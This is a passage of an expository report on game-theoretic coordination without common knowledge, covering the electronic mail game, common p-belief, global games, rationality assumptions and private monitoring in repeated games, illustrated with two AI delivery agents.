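Limiting the number of messages makes coordination much easier. Suppose the exchange always ends after ten messages. If all ten arrive, the last recipient is certain that they have, and the last sender is 99% sure. "All ten have arrived" is then evident 0.99-belief, so the agents can switch when it happens.

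| Communication, with ε = 0.01 | Messages that arrive | Order of mutual knowledge | Highest p for common p-belief | Can agents with q = 2/3 switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message, no reply due | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Unlimited confirmations | 1 | 1 | 0.4975 | No |
| Unlimited confirmations | 100 | 100 | 0.4975 | No |
| At most ten messages | 10 | 10 | 0.99 | Yes |

The single message is the best of these arrangements because it gets through 99% of the time, while all ten messages get through only 90%.

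More information can reduce common p-belief, as the unlimited confirmations do. In an example from Morris, two people at first know only that a fact has a prior probability of, say, 0.99, so the fact is common 0.99-belief. Each person then learns which of many small groups of states contains the true one, with one person's groups overlapping the other's like bricks in a wall. Both usually become certain of the fact, but it is no longer common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

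### Global games

Morris and Shin concede that endlessly exchanging confirmations is a foolish way to communicate, and that agents who could design their own system would avoid it. But the same difficulty arises when two agents measure the same thing with a little error. Economists study this case using global games, which Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993.

In their example, two agents each decide whether to invest. If both invest, each gets θ. An agent that invests alone gets θ − 1, and an agent that doesn't invest gets 0. In the report's notation, M is θ and L is 1 − θ, so the threshold q is 1 − θ. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria in which the agents don't randomise, one where both invest and one where neither does. If θ is above 1, each agent should invest whatever the other does, and if θ is below 0, neither should.

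Now suppose each agent sees only a private signal of θ, equal to θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Before seeing their signals, the agents consider every value of θ equally likely. An agent with signal x therefore has an expected value of x for θ, and thinks the other agent's signal is as likely to be above x as below it.

Suppose the other agent invests whenever its signal is above a cutoff k. An agent whose own signal is exactly k believes the other will invest with probability 1/2, so investing earns it k − 1/2 on average. At an equilibrium cutoff, the agent must be indifferent between investing and not investing, so k = 1/2.

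The case σ = 0.1 shows why there is no other equilibrium. An agent with a signal below 0 never invests, because it expects to lose even if the other joins. An agent with a signal slightly above 0 thinks there is nearly an even chance that the other's signal is below 0, so it shouldn't invest either. Investing could first break even at a signal of about 0.15. Since neither agent invests below 0.15, repeating the calculation raises that limit to 0.25, then 0.31, and so on toward 1/2. Agents with signals above 1 always invest, and the same reasoning from that end lowers the upper limit to 0.85, 0.75, 0.69 and so on toward 1/2. The only strategy left is to invest when the signal is above 1/2 and not when it is below.

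The cutoff doesn't depend on σ. If θ is 0.4 and the errors are tiny, both agents are almost certain that a joint investment would earn each of them about 0.4, but neither invests. With σ = 0.006, agents with signals of 0.4 have ten levels of 0.99-belief that θ is above 0.2. If it were common knowledge that θ is above 0.2, both investing would be an equilibrium. But Morris and Shin show that for p above one half, it is never common p-belief that θ exceeds any given number. Common p-belief would require an evident event marked out by some cutoff, and an agent exactly at that cutoff thinks the other is as likely to be below it as above.

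The agents don't need to reason through all these steps. Morris and Shin point out that in symmetric games with two actions, an agent reaches the same answer by treating every possible number of other joiners as equally likely. With two agents, each assigns a one-half chance to the other joining, so each takes the risk-dominant action. With ten agents, any one of whom can ruin the plan by staying out, the chance that all nine others join is 1/10. An agent then joins only if q is below 1/10, which means the gain from success must be more than nine times the loss from failure.

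The model itself makes the questionable assumption that agents have common knowledge of how the errors are distributed. Morris and Shin admit that this is hard to defend literally, but value the model as a simple way to produce realistic doubts about other people's beliefs. The argument also requires some possibility, however remote, that θ is below 0 or above 1, and it covers only private signals. Agents who hear a public announcement also learn something about what the others believe, so the announcement can affect their behaviour more than its content alone would justify.

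### What risk dominance protects

Doubt spreads in the same way in the mail game and the global game. In some situation, perhaps a very unlikely one, an agent is certain to play safe. In a neighbouring situation, its partner thinks this likely enough that it plays safe too, and so on until agents play safe in every situation. Shin and colleagues define the belief potential of an information system, which measures how strongly beliefs can spread through it this way. They prove that if an equilibrium is p-dominant for some p below the belief potential, it is the only one that survives. In the mail game, an agent keeps the old plan if it is at least 1/3 sure that its partner will keep it. Each unanswered message makes the agent 0.5025 sure of this, which is enough. To switch, an agent would have to be 2/3 sure that its partner will switch, so switching could not spread along the same chain.

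Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, asked which equilibria can withstand this kind of contagion. They call an equilibrium robust if, whenever the payoffs are very likely to be as described, there is an equilibrium in which agents behave in nearly the same way, whatever information they have about one another. Apart from borderline cases, every game with two players and two actions has exactly one robust equilibrium. In a stag hunt, it is the risk-dominant one.

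Their proof rests on a surprising link between how likely a fact is and how likely it is to be common p-belief. Suppose two agents start from the same prior, under which a fact fails with probability δ, and each agent knows whether its own part of the fact holds. For any p below one half, the fact is common p-belief with probability at least

1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

At p = 1/3 this is 1 − 2δ. A fact that is 99% likely in advance is therefore common 1/3-belief at least 98% of the time, however badly the agents communicate. No such guarantee exists when p is 1/2 or more. In the mail game, the change in the roads could be 99% likely in advance and still never be common 1/2-belief, if the link was reliable enough.

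For the delivery agents, with q = 2/3, risk dominance favors keeping the old plan, which is the failure their designers want to avoid. The designers could change this by making a lone switch easier to undo. If L fell from 2 to 0.5, q would fall to 1/3. Then, if the prior probability that the roads had changed were 99%, there would be an equilibrium in which both agents switched at least 98% of the time, whatever link they used.

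Another remedy is making each agent share the other's losses. Morris and Shin consider generals who suffer equally from a failed attack, whether or not they took part. If a delivery agent that keeps while the other switches also loses 2, switching is worthwhile once the probability that the other will switch too reaches 0.4. The same formula then guarantees an equilibrium in which both switch at least 97% of the time. Both guarantees require the good state to be very likely in advance, and the formula gives no guarantee at Vanderschraaf and Sillari's prior of 0.49 for changed roads.

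Kajii and Morris prove that the link between prior probability and common p-belief holds for n agents only if their values of p add up to less than 1. If ten agents with the same threshold q must all join, q must therefore be below 1/10. This makes a plan that needs all ten much more fragile than one that needs two, even if each agent's own gains and losses stay the same.

Even when a game has only one equilibrium and it is strict, that equilibrium can fail if the players' information departs slightly from common knowledge. Kajii and Morris describe three players in a ring, each of whom chooses heads, tails or a safe option that pays 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails wins 1 if the previous player chose the opposite, loses 1 if the previous player chose the same, and gets 0 if the previous player chose the safe option. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose the safe option.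 But suppose that in some very unlikely situation one player is bound to choose heads. If the next player is sure enough of this, she chooses tails, and the player after her chooses heads. If the players' information is suitably arranged, this chain continues until nobody ever chooses the safe option.

These results allow for long chains of overlapping doubts. Kajii and Morris find that every strict equilibrium is robust if the agents' information about payoffs is independent, or if there is a fixed limit on the number of possible states. The limit may help little in practice when there are many states. For two agents and n states, Morris's bound guarantees common 0.9-belief only if the one-at-a-time chain of beliefs holds at a probability of 1 − 0.1/2ⁿ, or about 0.9999 for ten states.

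### High-order doubts can also favour cooperation

Contagion doesn't always destroy cooperation. In the global game, agents with signals of 0.6 both invest, because each allows for the remote possibility that θ is above 1. Under common knowledge, they might both have chosen not to invest.

Suitable beliefs can make switching the only rational choice even when it is not risk-dominant. Suppose A sometimes has a contract that makes switching its best action whatever B does. B's first type knows that its own payoffs are the usual ones with M = 1 and L = 2, but is 90% sure that A has the contract. It should switch, since that earns at least 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average. An A without the contract that is 90% sure it faces this type of B should switch for the same reason, and so should a B that is 90% sure it faces this type of A. The chain can continue until both agents have any desired number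 of levels of mutual knowledge that A has no contract, and switching is still their only rational choice.

Weinstein and Yildiz proved a general theorem of this kind in 2007. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated elimination of actions that could never be best. The theorem assumes that for every action there is some conceivable state in which it is best whatever the others do. Then, for any rationalizable action and any number n, a change in an agent's beliefs can make that action its only rational choice while barely altering the first n levels of those beliefs. In a stag hunt, both actions are rationalizable, so such a change can make either one the only rational choice. An observer who had measured an agent's beliefs to ten levels could not predict its action from those measurements alone.

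This doesn't contradict Kajii and Morris, because Weinstein and Yildiz set no limit on how unusual the altered beliefs may be. If the agents in the contract example share a prior, each step along the chain must be one-ninth as likely as the one before. A then has the contract with probability 8/9, and the agents at the far end almost never occur. The formula for common p-belief gives a general limit. Keeping needs a probability of only 1/3, so some equilibrium preserves it with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where δ is now the chance that the payoffs are unusual. Switching can spread everywhere only if δ is at least one half, whereas keeping can spread from a situation with an arbitrarily small probability. When q is above one half, contagion is therefore more of a risk than a benefit for agents that share a prior and rarely have unusual payoffs.

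### When learning is enough

Agents that gather evidence over time may do better. Cripps, Ely, Mailath and Samuelson (2008) studied two agents who receive private signals about a fixed but unknown state. They proved that if each signal has finitely many possible values and each agent eventually learns the state, the state also becomes common p-belief for every p below 1. They call this common learning.

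The reason is easiest to see when the agents' errors are independent. Suppose A has seen enough signals to be 99% sure of the state, and that in this state B has a 99% chance of being equally sure. A is then about 98% sure that it is right about the state and that B agrees. The same holds for B, so their agreement is evident 0.98-belief. More signals bring that figure closer to 1. When the errors are correlated, Cripps and colleagues show that an agent with typical signals expects the other agent's signals to be even more typical. This can fail if there are infinitely many possible signals.

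Common learning assumes that the agents agree on what the signals mean. Liang (2020), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians*, drops that assumption. In one example, two governors see the same noisy public record of a growing epidemic and must choose between a strong and a weak lockdown. The strong lockdown is the better choice only if the epidemic is growing fast and both governors choose it. A governor who reads the data as showing fast growth may still choose the weak lockdown, because the other could reasonably read the same data differently. Liang proves that coordination on the strong lockdown becomes a safer prediction with more data and less noise. But if the set of reasonable ways to read the data is too large, even unlimited data may not make the prediction safe, because however much data there is, some reasonable way of reading it may need more. Two AI agents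 with identical logs but different training could face the same problem.

Agents that achieve common learning also need a way to decide when to act. In *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (Basu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018), two players receive private signals each period and see each other's actions, but cannot talk. They commonly learn whether investment is worthwhile, though in some equilibria they still fail to invest together. Basu and colleagues construct a better equilibrium, in which both players wait while signals accumulate and then invest if they are confident enough. If either fails to invest, both stop for a set period, gather more signals and try again. With probability 1, they eventually settle on the correct action for good. If they are patient enough, they earn almost as much as if they had known from the start whether investment was worthwhile.

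### Pooling signals on a network

Agents in a large network may need to coordinate only with their neighbours, and can share evidence with them first. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) shows that the shape of the network then determines whether the shared evidence is enough for them to coordinate.

In the model, a state is equally likely to be high or low, and each agent receives an independent signal that is correct with the same probability, say 0.6. Before acting, each agent sees the signals of everyone within r links of it. The risky action yields M if the state is high and all the agent's neighbours take it too, and loses L otherwise. As r grows, every agent becomes almost certain of the state. To take the risky action, each agent needs a local version of common q-belief, meaning that it must be at least q sure that the state is high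 and that each neighbour meets this same condition.

On a line, this fails whenever q is higher than the accuracy of a single signal, however large r is. In an example with q = 2/3 and r = 1, each agent sees three signals, its own and one from each side. A signal is 1 if it indicates that the state is high and 0 if it indicates that the state is low.

An agent that sees 0 0 0 thinks the high state is unlikely and plays safe. If an agent sees 1 0 0, its right-hand neighbour sees the last two of these signals and one more. Even if the state is high, that extra signal is a 0 with probability 0.4, in which case the neighbour sees 0 0 0 and plays safe. The agent is therefore at most 60% sure that its neighbour will take the risk, which is below 2/3, so it plays safe. The same reasoning applies to an agent that sees 1 1 0, because there is at least a 0.4 chance that its neighbour sees 1 0 0. It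 then applies to an agent that sees 1 1 1, whose neighbour may see 1 1 0, so that agent plays safe even though every signal it sees is favourable.

A larger radius makes the chain longer, but each agent still lacks exactly one of its right-hand neighbour's signals, which is just as unpredictable as before. Rospuskova and colleagues call the argument a spatial version of the electronic mail game, with distance along the line replacing the number of messages. If moving to the next agent adds at most m new signals, coordination is impossible when q is above 1 − 0.4ᵐ. For m = 3, that is 0.936, so coordination in a wider corridor fails only at higher thresholds.

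On a two-dimensional grid, the number of new signals grows with the radius. At r = 50, an agent sees 5,101 signals, and its neighbour sees 101 that it doesn't. The agent can't predict any one of those 101, but it can predict their average fairly well. In the high state, about 60% should be favourable, and the share is likely to be closer to 60% when the radius is larger. An agent that has seen strong evidence can therefore be confident that its neighbour has too.

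An agent can't rely only on the total number of favourable signals it sees, because an unfavourable patch near the edge of its view might influence some of its neighbours more. Rospuskova and colleagues therefore have each agent take the risk only if favourable signals are common enough in every large region where the views of some group of agents overlap. They prove that for any q below 1 and a large enough radius, agents who follow this rule are confident enough that their neighbours' signals will pass the same test. This gives an equilibrium in which each agent very probably takes the risk if the state is high and plays safe if it is low.

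The proofs assume that agents share their signals honestly. The failure on the line requires a stretch longer than 2r, so that the agents at its ends have no signals in common. In a short chain where everyone sees every signal, the failure does not occur. The grid's advantage is specific to games in which agents must learn whether the risk is worthwhile. Rospuskova and Tamuz, with Hutchcroft, studied agents who only need to make the same arbitrary choice, such as which side of the road to drive on, and found that a line can do better than a grid.

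## Whether the collapse depends on the assumptions about rationality

Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that two agents who had exchanged many messages would still fail to coordinate. If his conclusion is wrong about real agents, at least one of its assumptions is wrong about them too. The most doubtful assumptions are that confirmations are sent automatically, and that both agents reason perfectly and have common knowledge that they do.

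### One message without confirmations

Suppose A's program sends B a single message when the roads have changed, and B's program never replies. As before, M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.01. If B switches whenever it receives the message, switching earns A

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97

on average, while keeping earns 0, so A should switch. If B has the message, it is certain that A is switching, and it expects 1 from doing the same. If B has received nothing, it keeps, just as it does in the electronic mail game. These strategies are therefore an equilibrium, and the agents switch together 99% of the time when the roads have changed. With other numbers, the equilibrium exists whenever 1 − ε is at least q.

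Both agents ignoring the message is also an equilibrium. A can steer B away from it by writing "the roads have changed and I am switching". B has little reason to doubt this, because A does best to switch if B believes the message, and A would gain nothing by persuading B to switch if it meant to keep the old plan itself.

If B's program is set to confirm the message, A prefers to keep when it receives no confirmation, as in the electronic mail game. An agent acting alone cannot lose on average from free information, because it can always ignore the information. But A would act on the missing confirmation, and B knows this, so B now has to consider whether its confirmation arrived, which it did not have to do when none was expected.

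De Jaegher (2007) shows in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* that if the exchange has a fixed maximum length and the agents use the messages, each agent switches only if it has received every message it could have. With ε = 0.01, longer exchanges soon make both agents worse off.

| Maximum number of messages | A's average payoff once the roads have changed | B's average payoff once the roads have changed |
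|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| 3 | 0.951 | 0.970 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.886 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.359 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 |

B prefers a single message, and A prefers one message and one confirmation. Any longer exchange is worse for both agents than one of these.

### Choosing a policy in advance

A better decision theory might let A disregard the silence, and updateless decision theory is an obvious candidate. Under this theory, an agent chooses a complete policy, with an action for every possible observation, and judges that policy as if it had not yet observed anything. An updateless agent can always adopt the policy it would have followed in ignorance, so it might seem that A would switch whenever the roads have changed.

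But choosing policies in advance doesn't stop the induction, because A still has to compare policies against what B does. If B switches on receiving the first message, A averages 0.970 by ignoring the confirmation and 0.980 by waiting for it, so an updateless A waits. B's best response is to wait for A's next message, which raises B's average from 0.960 to 0.970 and lowers A's from 0.980 to 0.951. Each change moves the agents one row down the table and raises the average of the agent that makes it, but after two changes both agents are worse off than when they started.

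Evidential decision theory might do better, because it tells an agent to treat its own choice as evidence about how similar agents choose. Suppose A's decision to keep after one unanswered message is evidence that B will keep after one unanswered confirmation and that A itself will keep after two unanswered messages. Then A's small gain comes with a larger expected loss at higher message counts. This argument is strongest for an agent that also chooses its policy in advance.

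But it is hard to say why the agents should believe in these correlations. Different prior beliefs imply different correlations, and experience may undermine the agents' belief in them. If A has occasionally tried something unusual at one count, it will have noticed that its behaviour at other counts stayed the same. B's behaviour would be correlated with such an experiment only if B could predict it.

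If the agents could examine each other's reasoning before acting, they could discard any pair of policies that is worse for both than some other pair. The single-message policies would remain, but they are not an equilibrium when confirmations continue without limit, because A would gain by waiting for a reply. Something would therefore have to bind A to its single-message policy.

### Doubts about the partner's rationality

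Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, blames the collapse on the assumption that agents have common knowledge of each other's rationality. He imagines the two generals returning to court and explaining that they didn't attack because seventeen messages had not been enough. Attacking after that many messages would surely make sense, which is all Lederman means by "rational". He also points to experiments in which people often attack after a few messages.

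Lederman doubts that common belief, even if the generals have it by then, fully explains why they attack. A general could work out exactly which level of knowledge is missing, decide that any sensible person would attack after three messages anyway, and attack too.

The proof that a joint attack requires common belief assumes that each general attacks only if he believes the other will attack, and that if he attacks, he believes that he is attacking. It also assumes that the generals have common belief in both assumptions. If they attack, it follows that each believes they are both attacking. If each also believes that the other is rational in this sense, each believes that the other believes this, and so on. Each further level of belief in the attack requires a further level of belief in rationality. Lederman proves that if mutual belief in rationality stops at any finite order, a joint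 attack no longer requires common belief.

His model has six possible situations. Both generals attack in situations 1 to 4, only North attacks in 5, and neither attacks in 6. North cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. South cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, or 5 from 6.

In situation 4 North is reckless, because he attacks even though he thinks South may not. In situation 3 both generals are sure of a joint attack, so both are rational, but South thinks North may be reckless. In situation 1 both are rational, each believes that the other is, and each believes that the other believes it. They lack the next level of belief, and they attack without common belief that they will. Adding more situations to the row gives them as many levels of belief in each other's rationality as desired. Lederman suggests that strangers are often in this position, since each may wonder whether the other is a fanatic,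 or whether the other suspects him of being one.

He gives a similar model of the electronic mail game, with M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.1. A reckless A switches after sending one message and hearing nothing, although this loses it 0.58 on average. One type of B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is reckless. After one unanswered confirmation, this B expects to gain 0.37 by switching, so it should switch. A careful A that is 60% sure it faces this B should therefore switch once it has sent two messages. A second type of B, which is certain that A is careful, should also switch once it has sent two messages. When the careful A meets the second type of B, each is rational and certain that the other is too, and both switch after sending two messages.

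The reckless A plays the same role as the A whose contract made switching its best action. But doubts about rationality have to be substantial to prevent the collapse. With ε = 0.01, an agent whose message goes unanswered is 50.25% sure that its partner is one message behind, and it keeps if it is more than one-third sure that its partner will. If the partner's rationality is unrelated to how many messages arrive, the agent therefore only needs to be about 66% sure that its partner follows the same reasoning in order to keep. Common 0.67-belief in rationality is enough for the collapse, so it still happens when the agents are highly confident of rationality rather than certain. In Lederman's example, if the agents' beliefs came from a shared prior, A would have to be reckless 47% of the time.

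Lederman wants to show that switching can be rational, not that it is likely, so this doesn't refute him. But it makes his solution fragile, because the agents may lose their doubts as they get to know each other. Two copies of one program have good reason to expect each other to reason identically, so they might coordinate worse than two strangers.

Other games show that common knowledge of rationality can leave players worse off. Suppose two people each name an amount between $0 and $100. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it gets a $10 bonus unless they tie. With common knowledge of rationality, both name $0, since each would undercut any higher amount. A player who is unsure how far the other has taken this reasoning will name an amount only a little below what she expects the other to name, and both may earn much more. In the mail game, each agent likewise wants to require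 just one more confirmation than its partner does. If each is unsure how many the other requires, both may settle for a moderate number.

### Limited depth of reasoning

Agents may also stop reasoning before the induction is complete. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) gives each agent a level that limits how far it reasons. A level-0 agent follows a fixed rule, which in the paper's main model is to switch regardless of what it has observed. A higher-level agent chooses its best action given its beliefs about its partner, and always assumes that its partner's level is lower than its own.

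A level-1 A switches if the roads have changed, and a level-1 B switches if it has received anything. Suppose a level-2 A has sent one message and heard nothing. A level-0 B will switch anyway, but a level-1 B will switch only if the message arrived, which has probability 0.4975. A must therefore give level 0 a probability of at least 0.34 to be two-thirds sure that B will switch. Otherwise A keeps. A level-3 B with one unanswered confirmation faces a similar choice.

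Whether agents at higher levels need more messages before they switch depends on their beliefs about each other. If each is certain that its partner is exactly one level below it, the number of messages it needs grows with its level. A level-20 A, for example, switches only after sending eleven. But Strzalecki proves that if agents at high levels do not all become more than about 66% sure that their partner is nearly as sophisticated as they are, there is an equilibrium with some fixed number of messages after which agents at every level switch.

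The result can hold even if some agents have unlimited reasoning ability. If fewer than a third do, and they know this proportion, these agents also switch after enough messages, because each is more than two-thirds sure that its partner has limited reasoning and will switch.

Strzalecki's result depends heavily on what level-0 agents do. If they always keep, so does everyone else. If they choose at random, they must switch more than two-thirds of the time for the result to hold, so tossing a fair coin is not enough. A more plausible level-0 agent keeps at first and switches after enough messages. This also produces coordination, and even the level-0 agents then behave rationally.

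### Losing count

In *The E-Mail Game Revisited* (Dulleck, 2002), agents reason well but may lose count of the messages. Suppose A cannot tell whether its program has sent five messages or six. If it has sent five, B has sent four or five, and if it has sent six, B has sent five or six. These four cases are about equally likely, and B has sent at least five messages in three of them. So if B switches once it has sent five, A is about 75% sure that B will switch. That is above the threshold of 2/3, so A switches too. B can then switch safely at five, and both agents can switch at every higher count. A single gap in A's counting therefore changes what the agents do even when they have exchanged fifty messages and both know the count exactly.

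Dulleck finds that some gaps in telling message counts apart don't help the agents coordinate. If B cannot distinguish the first few messages from none, it keeps at those counts, and the induction continues from there. The induction also works if both agents count in threes and their groups of counts overlap by exactly half. But the agents can usually coordinate if A, which already knows the state of the roads, overlooks the first few messages instead.

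A practical version of the idea is to treat "five or more confirmations" as a single case because further counting isn't worth the effort. If both agents do this, an agent in that case is at least 99% sure that the other is in it too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to switch in that case and keep otherwise.

The proposal requires each agent to expect the other to stop counting. If B suspects that A still looks at the exact number, B has to consider the case where A sees exactly five and keeps, and the induction may start again. The proposal therefore seems to replace common knowledge of rationality with common knowledge that the agents won't reason too finely. Dulleck similarly assumes that when A loses count only some of the time, the agents have common knowledge of the probabilities, or at least common beliefs about them. It is also unclear why agents should start grouping at five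 rather than at some other number. Software designers can solve the problem more easily by hiding the count from both agents or stopping the confirmations.

### Voluntary messages and other changes

Agents that choose their own messages can stop confirming whenever they like. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) makes communication voluntary and costly. This restores the single-message equilibrium, though agents may also ignore messages altogether. De Jaegher's version of the game, with very small costs for sending messages and paying attention to them, has an equilibrium for every length of exchange up to the maximum. The agents can get stuck in an equilibrium with a long exchange. If B won't switch until it has received several messages, A will want confirmation that they arrived, and B will then want to know that A received its confirmations.

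De Jaegher argues that long exchanges survive only because each confirmation proves that the previous message arrived. An agent can send an ordinary "OK" without having received anything, so an "OK" is not proof that a message arrived.

Suppose the agents expect three messages, two from A and one from B, and both switch only if all three arrive. Now suppose A skips its first message and sends only its second. B receives it without having sent a confirmation, so it can tell that something is out of order. But sending a message lowers the sender's payoff, and A would have had no reason to send one if it planned to keep. B should therefore infer that A means to switch, and should switch too. One message is now enough for both to switch, so the agents have no reason to continue with the longer exchange.

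This reasoning rules out all equilibria in which the agents act on messages, except those with one message or with one message and one confirmation. It requires B to treat an unexpected message as a deliberate choice by a rational partner. An agent that took the message for a software fault would not draw the same conclusion. Lederman's solution is almost the opposite, because it relies on the possibility that the partner is not rational.

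De Jaegher's argument is less successful in larger groups. In *Three is a crowd* (De Jaegher and Rosenkranz, 2009), one agent learns of an opportunity that benefits them only if everyone acts. It can contact every other agent separately and wait for all their replies, which takes 18 messages in a group of ten. Passing a message along a chain and back to the first agent takes ten. If each message has a 1% chance of failing, all 18 messages arrive 83% of the time, and all ten arrive 90% of the time.

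Agents who expect the first arrangement may be unable to leave it. If the informed agent contacts only one partner to start a chain, that partner receives the same message as before and cannot tell that the others have received nothing. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz conclude that larger groups need formal rules about who talks to whom. However, De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, finds that making more confirmations available in larger groups can improve the chance of collective action, because the agents may require only a few of them before acting.

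Making one direction of the link less reliable can also restore coordination. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz describe a result of this kind that Dimitri published in 2004. Suppose A's messages fail 1% of the time and B's fail 5% of the time. If A sends a message and hears nothing, the probability that the message arrived is

0.99 × 0.05 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83.

This is above 2/3, so A can switch without waiting for a reply, and B can switch on receiving A's message. If the return link were more reliable, A would have more reason to worry when no reply arrived.

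### Whether coordination needs common knowledge

Some critics go further and argue that common knowledge never occurs outside theoretical models. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone is certain that it is, so the slightest doubt about whether everyone heard an announcement prevents it from becoming common knowledge. To remove such doubts, the group would need to recognise the announcement as a public event, which seems to require some common knowledge already.

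The standard definition also makes questionable assumptions about observation. It sorts possible worlds into cells, so if an agent cannot distinguish one world from a second, and cannot distinguish the second from a third, it cannot distinguish the first from the third. But someone looking at a cup on a desk may be unable to distinguish neighbouring positions while easily distinguishing the two ends of the desk. The definition also assumes that an agent never rules out the actual world, so its observations and calculations are never wrong.

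Common p-belief accommodates doubt better than common knowledge does, and may be what people usually mean by "common knowledge". It explains why the delivery agents fail to coordinate however many confirmations they exchange, but it does not solve their problem.

Lederman argues that people never have common knowledge or anything close to it, and that they coordinate based on how others have acted in similar situations. A's record of B switching after past messages could be enough for them to coordinate, without any reasoning about what B thinks A thinks.

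Defenders of common knowledge reply that it is the simplest explanation of people's behaviour. Lederman's thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, discusses two versions of this reply, one of them from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who argues that infinitely many implicit beliefs need not burden the mind. For example, someone can believe, for every weight above 2,000 pounds, that no human weighs more than that. Stalnaker thinks it would be harder to represent a situation in which a chain of beliefs holds for six levels and fails at the seventh. Lederman answers that people can leave possibilities open without representing each one. For every number above 100 trillion, he allows that there may be exactly that many stars, but he has never thought about most of those numbers.

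Dan Greco makes a different argument, that any theory of knowledge that rules out common knowledge conflicts with the best theories in the social sciences. Lederman replies that these theories use common knowledge as a simplification. Physicists treat moving objects as points when this gives accurate predictions, but they don't conclude that the objects have no size. Similarly, a model that assumes common knowledge may predict behaviour well without showing that anyone has it.

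Agents that always maximise their expected payoffs still need common q-belief to switch, as the earlier result showed. Lederman's reckless agent avoids this requirement because it switches at a loss. Agents acting on a learned habit could avoid it too, so long as they don't recalculate after each unanswered message.

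## Repeated cooperation when each agent keeps its own record

An agent that habitually cooperates is easy to exploit unless defection has consequences. In repeated dealings, the simplest deterrent is Skyrms's trigger strategy, or "grim trigger", in which a player defects forever after the other defects once. Skyrms's players always knew what the other had done, but a software agent may have to rely on only its own log, which may contain errors and which its partner cannot read.

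Subtracting 2 from each of Skyrms's payoffs simplifies the arithmetic. In each round, two agents that cooperate then earn 1 each, and two that defect earn 0. An agent that defects while its partner cooperates earns 2, and the partner loses 1. After every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Game theorists call agents more patient when this chance is higher, because later rounds then matter more.

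### Perfect, public and private monitoring

In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018) distinguish three ways agents may learn what the others did. The crucial difference among them is what becomes common knowledge.

| Monitoring | What an agent records each round | What is common knowledge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | What everyone did | Every past action |
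| Public | An entry that may be wrong but is the same for everyone | Every past entry, but not the actions behind them |
| Private | Its own entry, which may be wrong and may differ from the others' | Only the rules of the game, including how often errors occur |

*On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Sekiguchi, 2000) discusses a standard example of private monitoring from the economist George Stigler. Firms have agreed to keep prices high, but any of them can secretly offer a discount. Each firm sees only its own sales. If its sales fall, a rival may have cheated, or customers' tastes may have changed.

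Errors in a public record lower payoffs but don't confuse the agents. If a shared log wrongly records a defection, both agents start punishing in the same round, and each knows that the other will, so punishing is each agent's best response. This is why economists could prove "folk theorems" for perfect and public monitoring long before they had any for private monitoring. A folk theorem states that if agents are patient enough, any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each agent gets more than it could secure against the others' harshest punishment. These include the payoffs from full cooperation and many worse ones.

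Recent work on AI agents still relies on shared records. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies language-model agents that gossip about one another. It proves that the grim trigger can sustain cooperation when agents alternate between giving and receiving help. If help costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver, a one-in-three chance of another round is enough. But the proof assumes perfect public monitoring, meaning that everyone learns of any defection immediately.

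### How private records undo the grim trigger

Agents A and B now keep separate logs. Each log misrecords the partner's action with probability 0.01, independently of the other log, and both agents know this. Both plan to follow grim trigger, so both cooperate in round 1.

Suppose A's log then records "defect". B was certain to cooperate, so A concludes that its own log is wrong. B's log is right about A with probability 0.99, so A is 99% sure that B has seen no defection and will cooperate in round 2.

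If A punishes anyway, it earns 2.01 on average over the remaining rounds if B is still cooperating, and 0 if B has also recorded a false defection. Its overall average is 0.99 × 2.01 ≈ 1.99. If A ignores the entry and otherwise keeps following the grim trigger, it earns 2.44 if B is still cooperating and loses 1.01 if B is not, which averages

0.99 × 2.44 − 0.01 × 1.01 ≈ 2.41.

So A should ignore the entry, and more accurate logs strengthen this conclusion. If one entry in a million were wrong, A would be 99.9999% sure that B had seen nothing wrong.

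B can work this out too. If A will ignore a "defect" entry from round 1, B can defect in that round and earn 2 instead of 1 without being punished later. The agents can't start by punishing "defect" entries from round 2 instead, because if both ignore the entries from round 1, both are certain to cooperate in round 2, and a "defect" entry from that round must also be an error. The same argument applies to round 3 and every later round. If no entry ever leads to punishment, each agent does better by always defecting.

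Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general theorem of this kind in 1991, as Sekiguchi reports. If agents don't randomise, and their records are independent once their actions are fixed, then in general they can only be in equilibrium by playing an equilibrium of the one-round game in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means always defecting.

*Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) shows that the grim trigger can survive if agents tend to make the same errors at the same time. After a "defect" entry, A has to choose between continuing with the grim trigger and defecting for good. This is a stag hunt in which A gains 0.43 by continuing if B is still cooperating and loses 1.01 if B is not, so A should continue only if the probability that B is still cooperating is at least q = 1.01/1.44, or about 0.70. If half of A's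 errors come from a faulty sensor that also misleads B, A is only 50% sure that B is still cooperating, so it should punish. With these payoffs, the grim trigger works if the agents share at least about 30% of their errors.

### Randomising the first move

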